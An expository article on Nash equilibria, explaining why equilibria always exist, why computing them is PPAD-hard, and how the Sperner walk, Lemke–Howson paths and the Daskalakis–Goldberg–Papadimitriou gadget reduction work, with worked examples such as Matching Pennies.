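# Equilibria that exist but cannot be found: computation, learning and prediction among interacting AI agents

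## Games, equilibria and what it means to find one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each make a choice and the result for each depends on the choices of all. Examples include firms setting prices, drivers choosing routes, animals contesting a territory and software agents bidding against one another. The theory's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one. Economists have since used equilibria to predict behaviour in auctions, oligopolies and arms control, and the concept is an obvious first tool for predicting what large numbers of interacting AI agents will do. But someone can know that an equilibrium exists without knowing which strategies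 make it up or whether the players will ever reach it.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. A pure strategy is one definite action, such as turning left, or, in a game with several moves, a complete plan for every position that might come up. The payoffs of a small game can be written in a table, but the table grows quickly as players join. Thirty players with two actions each have just over a billion combinations, and each combination needs thirty payoffs.

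Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Its payoff is the average of those actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff when the other players' strategies are held fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

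Nash also gave a simple test for an equilibrium. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so any weight on an inferior action lowers the average. A combination of strategies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when each player uses only actions that are best against the other players' strategies. Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking a proposed one, which only requires comparing a finite list of actions for each player.

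### Matching Pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each put down a coin at the same time. If the faces match, Even takes Odd's coin, and if they differ, Odd takes Even's. Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one the loser would do better by turning its coin over. So at least one player must randomise in any equilibrium.

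Suppose Odd plays heads with probability q. Even then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. At q = 0.6 these are 0.2 and −0.2, so Even's only best response is to always play heads. But if Even always plays heads, Odd's only best response is to always play tails, which makes q equal to 0 rather than 0.6. The same argument rules out every q above 1/2 and, with heads and tails exchanged, every q below 1/2, so q must be 1/2 in equilibrium. Even must also play heads half the time, because otherwise Odd would have a single best response and q would not be 1/2. When both players mix half and half, each action earns 0 on average and neither player can gain by changing, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

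Even's payoffs determined Odd's probabilities in this calculation. If Even instead wins 7 when both coins show heads, and all other payoffs stay the same, Even is indifferent between its actions when 7q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, which gives q = 1/5. Odd's equilibrium strategy changes although its own payoffs do not, while Even still mixes half and half. A player therefore has to know the other player's payoffs to work out its own equilibrium strategy.

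### Close to equilibrium

Exact equilibria can be awkward to write down. Nash's example of a simplified three-player poker game has a single equilibrium, and one of its probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, an irrational number close to 0.308. Partly for this reason, computer scientists usually settle for an approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In Matching Pennies, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose Odd plays heads half the time while Even plays heads 55 per cent of the time. Odd could raise its average payoff from 0.50 to 0.55 by always playing tails, and Even could gain nothing by changing, so the pair of strategies is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

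The name is not quite standard. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, reserve "ε-Nash" for a stricter condition, under which no player ever uses an action that falls more than ε short of its best one. They also show how to quickly convert an equilibrium of the looser kind into one of the stricter kind, though with a larger ε. With two players, an ε of 0.0001 in the loose sense becomes about 0.05 in the strict sense.

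In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain much by changing strategy alone, but the players' strategies may be far from any true equilibrium. If each player chooses between actions A and B, and A always gives a tiny amount δ more than B whatever the others do, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play A. Everyone playing B is still a δ-Nash equilibrium, even though no player is choosing the equilibrium action. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) has a case with the same features, where each player forgoes only δ at a normalised distance of one from the unique equilibrium. This matters to anyone who uses approximate equilibria to predict behaviour rather than payoffs.

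### Fast, slow and impossible computations

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of its input, which for a game is roughly the length of the payoff table. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. It takes exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor each time the input grows by one unit, as 2ⁿ does. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, with an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years. Increasing the input size to 101 adds about 3 per cent to the first running time and doubles the second.

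Trying every possibility typically takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One could test every group of 300 users, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

Most claims that a problem is hard rest on an unproven assumption that no fast algorithm exists, and such assumptions can fail. For decades researchers assumed that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of short logical conditions all at once, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. Such a result can still have no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation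 of ETH*, calculates that a similar algorithm, which OpenAI announced in the same month, still amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Growth rates describe what happens as inputs become very large. They are usually a good guide to practice, but a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use, and a problem that is hard in general can be easy on the cases people care about.

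Computability is more basic than speed. A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer to every instance and then stops, however long that takes. Some problems are not computable, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

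### Three ways to arrive at an equilibrium

"Finding" an equilibrium can mean that an analyst computes it from the payoffs, that the players reach it through repeated play, or that the players reason their way to it by predicting each other. Nash's theorem guarantees none of these, and each faces a different obstacle.

Finding an equilibrium can take an analyst too long. In a two-player game, Nash's test lets the analyst search by guessing which actions each player uses. For each guess, a computer can quickly solve a set of linear equations and inequalities to find the probabilities. If there is no solution, the guess was wrong and the analyst tries another. With ten actions each, there are 1,023 possible sets of actions per player and about a million pairs to try. With a hundred actions each, there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs. Nash remarked that the work grows "rather rapidly" with the complexity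 of the game, and that anything much bigger than his poker example might require approximate methods. Much better algorithms than blind guessing exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every game, and Daskalakis and colleagues gave strong evidence that nobody will.

Players who meet repeatedly don't need an analyst to find an equilibrium for them. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace this idea to the last pages of Nash's doctoral thesis, where it went largely unnoticed for decades. Nash called it the "mass action" interpretation. Each position in the game has a large population of participants, who need not understand the game's structure or be capable of complicated reasoning. They only notice which actions have worked well. A mixed strategy then describes the share of a population that plays each action. For example,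 half of those in Odd's position might play heads and half tails.

In the same seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull worked out what this picture implies. Suppose people copy actions that are doing better than average, and every action has some users at the start. If the share of the population using each action settles down, the shares settle at a Nash equilibrium. Every action needs some initial users because a population that all begins with the same action has nothing else to copy, and can stay put while a better action goes unused. The main obstacle to reaching equilibrium through play is that play may never settle down. In Matching Pennies, for example, suppose the players start from two heads and take turns switching to a best response. Odd switches to tails, Even follows to tails, Odd goes back to heads, and Even follows again, so after four moves they are back where they began.

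Daskalakis and colleagues write of equilibria that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If simple players reliably reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, simulating them on a computer would be a fast way to compute it. So when an equilibrium is slow to compute, players are also slow to reach it, at least if a computer can quickly simulate their every step. But players can also fail to reach an equilibrium that is easy to compute, as in Matching Pennies, where the two players above keep cycling even though a few lines of algebra solve the game.

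The remaining route to an equilibrium is reasoning, which was the standard textbook account for a long time. In his thesis, Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like. He assumed that it should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last requirement. Uniqueness is a strong assumption, though. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players each earn 1 if they choose matching actions and lose 10 if they do not. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one for each way of matching, and a third in which both players choose between the two actions with equal probability. A player who knows all three still does not know what to do, and if the two players aim at different pure equilibria, both lose 10.

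Even when a game has only one equilibrium, the players have to know a lot about each other. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for the players' expectations to form an equilibrium. Players don't need to randomize. Each picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe what the other players expect that action to be. With two players, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium if each knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. With three or more, the expectations must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players' beliefs must also come from a common prior, so that they differ only because the players have received different information. These conditions aren't necessary, since players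 can reach an equilibrium by accident, but examples in the paper show that the result no longer holds if any one of them is dropped.

Aumann and Brandenburger begin with players who already know one another's expectations. How players could come to know them is a separate problem. Suppose Odd is a program that computes exactly which face Even will show and then shows the other one, while Even is a program that computes which face Odd will show and matches it. Their predictions cannot both be right, for much the same reason that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Letting the predictions be random removes the contradiction, but no computer can run a device that predicts in this way for every program, including programs that consult the device. Computability is therefore the obstacle for agents that reason about each other without limit.

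## Why an equilibrium always exists and why the proof does not locate it

Nash proved his theorem by defining a rule for adjusting any combination of strategies and showing that the rule leaves a combination unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium. A theorem from topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one combination unchanged, but it does not identify which.

### Nash's map

The rule, or map, shifts probability towards actions that would do better. Take any combination of mixed strategies. For each of a player's actions j, let the gain gⱼ be the amount by which always playing j would beat the player's present average payoff, or zero if it would not beat it. If the player now uses j with probability xⱼ, and has n actions in all, the new probability is

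xⱼ′ = (xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In Matching Pennies, suppose Even plays heads half the time and Odd plays heads with probability 0.6. Even earns 0.2 from heads, −0.2 from tails and 0 on average, so heads has a gain of 0.2 and tails has none. Even's new probability of heads is (0.5 + 0.2)/1.2, or about 0.583. Odd earns 0 from either action because Even mixes half and half, so Odd stays at 0.6. If both players mix half and half, every gain is zero and neither player's probabilities change.

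At an equilibrium every action's gain is zero, so the map changes nothing. To show the converse, Nash considered the least profitable action that a player uses. The player's average payoff is taken over this action and others at least as good, so this action cannot beat the average and its gain is zero. The map therefore divides its probability by 1 plus the sum of all the player's gains. If the probability is unchanged, that sum must be zero, so none of the player's actions beats the average. When this holds for every player, the combination is an equilibrium.

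The map is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the strategies makes only a small change in the result. Payoffs are computed from the probabilities by multiplying and adding, cutting off negative gains at zero introduces no jumps, and neither does the division, because the denominator is never less than 1. A map that sent each player straight to a best response would not be continuous. In Matching Pennies, for example, Even's best response jumps from always tails to always heads as Odd's probability of heads passes 1/2.

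Continuity lets Nash use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies to any closed, bounded region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and it states that every continuous map from such a region into itself leaves at least one point where it is. The combinations of mixed strategies in a game form a region of this kind. In Matching Pennies it is a square, with Even's probability of heads along one side and Odd's along the other. The conditions on the region matter, since rotating a ring moves every point of it. (A relative of the theorem shows that reflective oracles exist, the devices with which idealised programs could predict one another.)

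Applying the map repeatedly does not reliably find the fixed point. Starting from 0.5 for Even and 0.6 for Odd, the first three steps lead to (0.583, 0.6), (0.643, 0.5) and (0.643, 0.389). The distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.10 to 0.18.

### A walk through a coloured triangle

One proof of Brouwer's theorem does suggest a search method. It uses Sperner's lemma. *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, by Jiang and Leyton-Brown, also proves Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma, and then proves Nash's theorem from Brouwer's. Suppose a triangle is cut into small triangular cells and every corner of every cell is coloured red, yellow or blue. The three corners of the large triangle must have different colours, and a cell corner on one of its sides must have the colour of one of that side's two ends. Cell corners inside the triangle can have any colour. Sperner's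 lemma states that at least one cell then has corners of all three colours.

In this example the letters stand for the colours and the numbers only name the points:

```
            B1
         B2    Y3
      B4    R5    Y6
   B7    Y8    Y9    Y10
R11   R12   R13   Y14   Y15
```

A door is an edge between a red point and a neighbouring yellow point. Doors to the outside can only be on the bottom side, because the left side has no yellow points and the right side has no red ones. The bottom side starts red and ends yellow, so the colour changes an odd number of times along it, and the number of outside doors is odd. Here there is one, between R13 and Y14.

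A cell with all three colours has exactly one door. A cell with red and yellow corners but no blue one has two doors, and all other cells have none. So anyone who enters a cell through a door either has found a three-coloured cell or can leave through the other door. From the outside door, the walk passes through the cells R13-Y14-Y9, R13-Y9-Y8 and R12-R13-Y8 and ends in R12-Y8-B7, which has all three colours.

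The walk cannot enter a cell twice, because that cell would need a third door. There are finitely many cells, so the walk must either stop in a three-coloured cell or leave through the bottom. Each walk that leaves uses two outside doors. The number of outside doors is odd, so they cannot all be paired, and at least one walk must end in a three-coloured cell, which completes the parity argument for the lemma.

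To get from colours to fixed points, we describe each point of the triangle by three weights that add up to 1, one for each outer corner. Given a continuous map, we give each point the colour of a corner whose weight is positive there and does not increase under the map. Such a corner always exists because the weights still add up to 1 afterwards. A point on a side has no weight on the opposite corner, so it never gets that corner's colour, as Sperner's rule requires. A three-coloured cell therefore has three neighbouring points, one for each weight, where that weight does not increase. As the grid gets finer, these cells shrink and crowd around some point, and by continuity none of the three weights increases there. None can decrease either, because their sum is fixed, so the map leaves that point where it is.

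On a grid of any given fineness, a three-coloured cell marks a point that the map barely moves, and for Nash's map such a point is an approximate equilibrium. With more players or actions, the region has more dimensions and the walk needs more colours, but it works in the same way. Daskalakis and colleagues give a formula for a grid that is fine enough. For a game with two players, ten actions each and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 17.5 billion steps along each side, or about 10¹⁷³ grid points. They chose it to simplify a proof, not to reduce computation, and the guessing method from the previous section needs only about a million guesses for a game of this size. But even on a coarse grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the walk may pass through a large share of them. Daskalakis and colleagues also cite an earlier result on Brouwer's theorem in general,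 which shows that any method limited to evaluating a map at chosen points takes exponential time on some maps.

### End-of-the-Line and PPAD

The colours and the geometry can be removed from this argument, leaving a large collection of places, a known starting point, and a local rule for stepping from one place to the next. Computer scientists call the resulting problem End-of-the-Line.

A directed graph has 2ⁿ nodes, each named by a different string of n bits. The graph is specified by two circuits, in effect short programs, rather than written out in full. Each circuit takes a node's name and returns a node's name. S returns a candidate successor and P returns a candidate predecessor. An edge runs from v to a different node w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Every node therefore has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths, closed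 loops and isolated nodes. The node 00…0 has an outgoing edge but no incoming one. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

Such a node must exist, because the path from 00…0 cannot revisit a node and so has to end. Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the circuits a few times. But the path may have up to 2ⁿ nodes, so following it can take exponential time. A faster method would have to extract information from the circuits other than the next node on the path.

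In the triangle, the cells are the nodes, and the rule "go through doors with the red point on your left" gives the edges their direction. The walk from the bottom ends at R12-Y8-B7, but the triangle has another path, which circles R5 and never touches the outside. It starts at one three-coloured cell, B4-R5-Y8, and ends at another, B2-Y3-R5. All three cells are correct answers, including the one where the second path starts.

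PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. In a reduction, one fast procedure turns any instance of the problem into a pair of circuits, and another turns any answer for those circuits into a solution of the original instance. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class in 1991. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD by turning any game into a walk through coloured cells. They also showed that any End-of-the-Line problem can be turned into a three-player game, which makes finding an equilibrium PPAD-hard.

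### Why NP-hardness is the wrong yardstick

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-hard. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be satisfied. Finding an equilibrium differs from 3-SAT because every game has an equilibrium, while some lists of conditions have no solution.

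Suppose someone found a fast way to turn each list of conditions into a game, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the list has a solution. For every list without a solution, an equilibrium of its game would then be a short proof that none exists, since anyone could check the equilibrium and read off the answer. This would mean that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists do not believe. When a list has a solution, the solution itself is a short proof, but nobody knows of anything comparable for lists without one.

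So computing an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard, but that does not make it easy. The argument also applies only when any equilibrium will do. An equilibrium with a special property, such as a total payoff above some figure, may not exist, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that problems of this sort are typically NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

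In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a path-following method for two-player games that finds an exact equilibrium without a grid. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) works through the method on the following game, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Action 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Action 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

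A player's strategy is labeled with the number of each of that player's actions it doesn't use and the number of each of the other player's actions that is a best response to it. A pair of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium exactly when their labels together include all five numbers, because a missing number would belong to an action that a player uses even though it is not a best response.

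The algorithm starts from an artificial point where neither player plays anything. All five actions are unused, so all the labels are present. The analyst drops one label, here label 2, and the row player starts to play action 2. Each move after that brings in one new label. If the new label is a duplicate, the other player's strategy moves to drop its copy. If the new label is 2, the set is complete and the algorithm stops.

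| Move | Row player | Row labels | Column player | Column labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | 1, 2, 3 | nothing | 4, 5 |
| 1 | action 2 | 1, 3, 5 | nothing | 4, 5 |
| 2 | action 2 | 1, 3, 5 | action 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3/5 on action 2, 2/5 on action 3 | 1, 4, 5 | action 5 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3/5 on action 2, 2/5 on action 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1/3 on action 4, 2/3 on action 5 | 2, 3 |

In the third move, for example, the row player shifts weight from action 2 to action 3, which is the best response to action 5, until the column player becomes indifferent between 4 and 5. The next move is unique if the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no strategy has more best responses than the number of actions it uses. The path can't return to an earlier point, for the same reason that the walk through the triangle can't, so it has to end at an equilibrium. This proves Nash's theorem for nondegenerate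 two-player games without Brouwer's theorem.

The algorithm appears to be fast in practice, but *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games on which it is very slow. The analyst can choose only which label to give up, and in these games every choice leads to a long path. When each player has d actions, the shortest path has 4 moves for d = 2, 16 for d = 6 and 68 for d = 10, and the length grows roughly like 1.43ᵈ. By the paper's formula, a game with a hundred actions per player takes about 10¹⁶ moves, or four months at a billion moves a second. These games are easy to solve another way, because their only equilibrium uses every action, so guessing that all actions are in use finds it at once. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games with d actions for one player and 2d for the other, listed in random order, where guessing takes exponential time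 on average as well.

There is almost certainly no shortcut to the end of a long Lemke–Howson path. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, showed that finding any of the equilibria that the algorithm can return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem in the class.

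This is a much stronger kind of hardness than membership in PPAD suggests. End-of-the-Line accepts any endpoint, but Goldberg and colleagues started from Other End of This Line, which accepts only the end of the path that begins at 00…0. In the triangle, it is easy to see that B2-Y3-R5 has three colours, but finding out whether the walk from the bottom ends there requires taking the walk. Because the analyst can choose which label to give up first, their proof puts two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that at least one copy does not contain the chosen label.

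The same paper covers a well-known theory of which equilibrium players will choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players start from a simplified game with an obvious solution and follow its equilibrium as the game gradually changes into the real one. This "tracing procedure" selects a single equilibrium for almost all games, which makes it attractive as a prediction, but Goldberg and colleagues proved that computing that equilibrium is PSPACE-complete even with two players. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) discusses other path-following methods, including Scarf's algorithm for approximate equilibria with any number of players.

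### Equilibria of index +1

One can also require more than just any equilibrium but less than the one at the end of a particular path. In a nondegenerate two-player game, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, a notion Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1974. Von Stengel defines it using the two players' payoff tables, with a constant added if necessary to make the payoffs positive, and with only the k actions that each player uses in the equilibrium. The index is the sign of the product of the two tables' determinants, reversed if k is even.

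The example game has three equilibria. The algorithm found one of them above, and another consists of actions 1 and 4. Both have index +1. In the third, the row player puts probability 2/3 on action 1 and 1/3 on action 2, and the column player puts probability 2/3 on action 4 and 1/3 on action 5. Its determinants are 9 and 8 and k is 2, so its index is −1. The indices of all equilibria always add up to +1, as they do here, so at least one equilibrium must have index +1.

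The index also gives each Lemke–Howson path a direction, from its −1 end to its +1 end, because the two ends have opposite indices. The artificial starting point counts as −1, so when the algorithm starts there it can only return equilibria of index +1. This is why no choice of label in the example leads to the third equilibrium.

In *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (September 2026), Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is among the hardest problems in the class PPADS. PPADS is the counterpart of PPAD for a stricter version of End-of-the-Line, in which the answer must be a node where a path ends, not one where a path starts. Every such node also solves the ordinary problem, so the stricter version is at least as hard, but nobody knows whether it is harder. To prove their result, Kontogiannis and colleagues turned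 an arbitrary End-of-the-Line graph into a game and tracked the sign at every stage, so that each equilibrium of index +1 leads back to the end of a path.

The sign of the index matters for predicting play. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite earlier work on a broad family of learning rules, which found that an isolated equilibrium can only be stable if its index is +1. An equilibrium is stable if players who start close to it stay close and eventually return to it. In Nash's example of two players who lose 10 if they fail to match, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. If either player favors one action slightly over the half-and-half mixture, the other does best to always play that action, so play moves away from the mixed equilibrium. But an index of +1 does not guarantee stability. The only equilibrium of Matching Pennies has index +1, yet players who take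 turns switching to a best response cycle without settling on it.

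## The proof that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard

Nash turned every game into a continuous map whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from an arbitrary End-of-the-Line problem. They drew its graph as a line inside a cube, defined a continuous map whose fixed points all lie near the ends of that line, and built a game whose equilibria reveal the fixed points. Each step takes polynomial time, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast way to solve End-of-the-Line and every other problem in PPAD. The construction also shows that finding approximate equilibria and finding approximate Brouwer fixed points are equally hard, which explains why Nash needed a theorem as strong as Brouwer's.

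### Drawing the graph inside a cube

If the graph's nodes have n-bit names, the construction cuts the cube into 2ⁿ⁺⁴ slices in each direction. For n = 96 this gives 2³⁰⁰ small cells. A circuit computes the colour of any cell from its coordinates, so nobody has to list the cells. Each of the four colours stands for a small shift. Colours 1, 2 and 3 stand for a shift of α along the first, second and third axis, and colour 0 stands for a shift of −α along all three. The map moves the centre of each cell by the shift for its colour and blends the shifts between centres.

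These shifts can cancel only if all four are present. Without colour 0, every shift is forwards. Without colour 1, nothing offsets colour 0 along the first axis, and the same is true of colours 2 and 3 along the second and third axes. The map therefore has fixed points only near places where cells of all four colours meet, much like the three-coloured cells in Sperner's triangle.

Each node of the graph gets a jointed line inside the cube, and each edge gets another that joins the end of one node's line to the start of the next. The third dimension leaves room for these lines to pass one another without touching. Inside the cube, cells away from the lines have colour 0. The four cells around each stretch of line have colours 1, 2, 3 and 3, forming a sheath that separates the line from colour 0. All four colours meet only where the sheath is open, which happens wherever a path starts or ends,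 except at the start of the path from 00…0. That start lies in a corner of the cube, where the colours on the faces close the sheath. So every place where four colours meet gives an answer to the End-of-the-Line problem.

The circuit that computes the colours is small. The coordinates of the line's corners encode the names of the nodes, so the circuit can read off which nodes a line through a given cell might connect. It then runs S and P, the circuits that define the graph, to check whether those nodes are connected.

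### A game that halves a number

The next step is to build a game that can run this circuit. A player with two actions, 0 and 1, can represent a number between 0 and 1 through the probability that it plays 1. Daskalakis and colleagues designed small games, called gates, in which some players' numbers determine another player's number at every equilibrium.

A gate that halves a number has three players, called Input, Output and Mediator. Output receives a payoff of 1 if its action differs from Mediator's and 0 otherwise.

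| Output's payoff | Mediator: 0 | Mediator: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output: 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mediator's payoff depends on Input if Mediator plays 0, and on Output if Mediator plays 1.

| Mediator's payoff | Input 0, Output 0 | Input 0, Output 1 | Input 1, Output 0 | Input 1, Output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator: 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mediator: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that Input plays 1 and y the probability that Output plays 1. On average, Mediator earns x/2 from action 0 and y from action 1. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.4, Mediator earns 0.3 from action 0 and 0.4 from action 1, so it always plays 1. But then Output does best to always play 0, which makes y equal to 0 rather than 0.4. The same contradiction arises whenever y is greater than x/2. If y is less than x/2, Mediator always plays 0 and Output does best to always play 1. That makes y equal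 to 1, which is not less than x/2. So y must be exactly x/2 at equilibrium, which is 0.3 when x is 0.6. Mediator is then indifferent between its actions, and it plays each half the time, which leaves Output indifferent too.

The argument holds whatever Input's payoffs are, so Input can be the output player of another gate, and Output can be the input to further gates. The same reasoning shows that y is within ε of x/2 at an approximate equilibrium in the strict sense, where every action a player uses has an expected payoff within ε of the best.

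Other operations change only Mediator's payoff. In each case below, Mediator earns z on average from action 1, where z is Output's number, and Output still earns 1 by differing from Mediator.

| Operation | Mediator's average payoff from action 0 | Output's number at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a constant a | a | a |
| Multiply x by a constant a | ax | ax, or 1 if that is smaller |
| Add x and y | x + y | x + y, or 1 if that is smaller |
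| Subtract y from x | x − y | x − y, or 0 if that is larger |
| Multiply x by y | xy | xy |

There are also logic gates, whose inputs are players that always play 0 or always play 1. In the "or" gate, for example, the output player earns 1/2 if it plays 0. If it plays 1, it earns 1 when at least one input plays 1, and nothing otherwise.

### Closing the loop

Three players in the full game represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. Other players work out which cell the point is in by extracting the binary digits of each coordinate. If a coordinate is 0.7, a comparator gate outputs 1 as the first digit because 0.7 is more than 1/2. A subtraction gate then takes away 1/2, leaving 0.2, which is less than 1/4, so the second digit is 0, and so on. Logic gates then run the colour circuit on these digits. Addition and subtraction gates apply the resulting shift to the coordinates, and the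 shifted coordinates feed back into the three original players. At equilibrium, each coordinate must equal itself plus its shift, so the shift must be zero.

The difficulty is that a comparator cannot have a fixed output when its two inputs are equal. Suppose a comparator outputs 1 if its input is below 0.3 and 0 if it is above, and its output is fed back as its input. An input below 0.3 would have to be 1, and an input above 0.3 would have to be 0, so the input and output must both be 0.3. With a threshold of 0.4, they would both have to be 0.4. Nash's theorem guarantees that both games have an equilibrium, so the output in a tie has to remain free. When a point lies on the boundary between two cells, some of its "digits" can therefore be arbitrary numbers. The colour circuit can then return a meaningless result, and the game might have an equilibrium at a point where the four colours do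 not meet.

Daskalakis and colleagues solved this by averaging. Their game runs the calculation at 41³ = 68,921 points on a tiny grid around the original point. The grid is much smaller than a cell, so in each direction at most one of its 41 positions is too close to a boundary. This makes at most 5,043 of the calculations, about 7 per cent, unreliable. If the reliable ones lacked any of the four colours, their shifts along some axis would add up to at least α/5 times the number of reliable points, which is more than the unreliable ones could cancel. An equilibrium therefore exists only close to a point where all four colours meet.

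### From many players to two

This game has many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. Daskalakis and colleagues turned it into a game with few players by having a few representatives play on behalf of the original players. Each representative's move is to name one of its clients and an action for that client. If the representatives name a client and everyone who affects its payoff, the client's representative receives the payoff the client would have received from those actions.

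A representative might neglect clients with low payoffs. To prevent this, the representatives also play a version of Matching Pennies in pairs, for high stakes. Each numbers its clients, and one of the pair wins a large sum M from the other whenever both name clients with the same number. A representative who favours some clients can then be exploited, so at equilibrium each names all its clients almost equally often. The stakes do not depend on which action a representative names for a client, so only the client's own payoffs determine how often the representative names each action. Dividing the probability of "client 7 plays 1" by the probability of "client 7" gives that client's strategy in the original game.

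Two clients cannot share a representative if they affect each other or the same third player, because a representative names only one client at a time. In the addition gate, both inputs and the output affect Mediator, so these four players need four different representatives. This is why the original result was for four players. *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (Chen and Deng, 2005) reports that two teams independently reduced the number to three within weeks.

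Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in two-player games, meaning that the problem is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. Many researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, because linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, quickly solves those in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and because the colouring method seemed to need at least three representatives.

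The addition gate shows how their proof works. Mediator's payoff from action 0 is x + y, the sum of a contribution from each input. A representative who names the inputs one at a time still delivers both contributions on average, so the two inputs can share a representative. One representative can therefore act for all the players that carry numbers, and the other for all the mediators. This would not work for multiplying two numbers, because Mediator would then earn something only when both inputs play 1 at once, but the construction only needs to multiply by constants.

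The hardness also does not depend on finely tuned payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues cite later results showing that finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games remains PPAD-complete even when payoffs take only two values.

### How much precision the proof needs

In the original proof, an approximate equilibrium reveals the answer only if ε is extremely small. When cell coordinates have 100 bits, ε is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. No real player would care about a gain of that size, so on its own the proof does not show whether finding a useful approximation is hard.

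The cells have to be tiny because a three-dimensional cube with exponentially many cells has exponentially many along each side. In 2006, Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng avoided this by using a cube with many dimensions. To get 2³⁰⁰ cells, a three-dimensional cube needs 2¹⁰⁰ along each side, but a cube with 100 dimensions needs only eight. They proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player is still PPAD-complete when ε shrinks only as fast as an inverse power of n, such as 1/n. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. Proving hardness for an ε that stays constant as games grow requires other methods.

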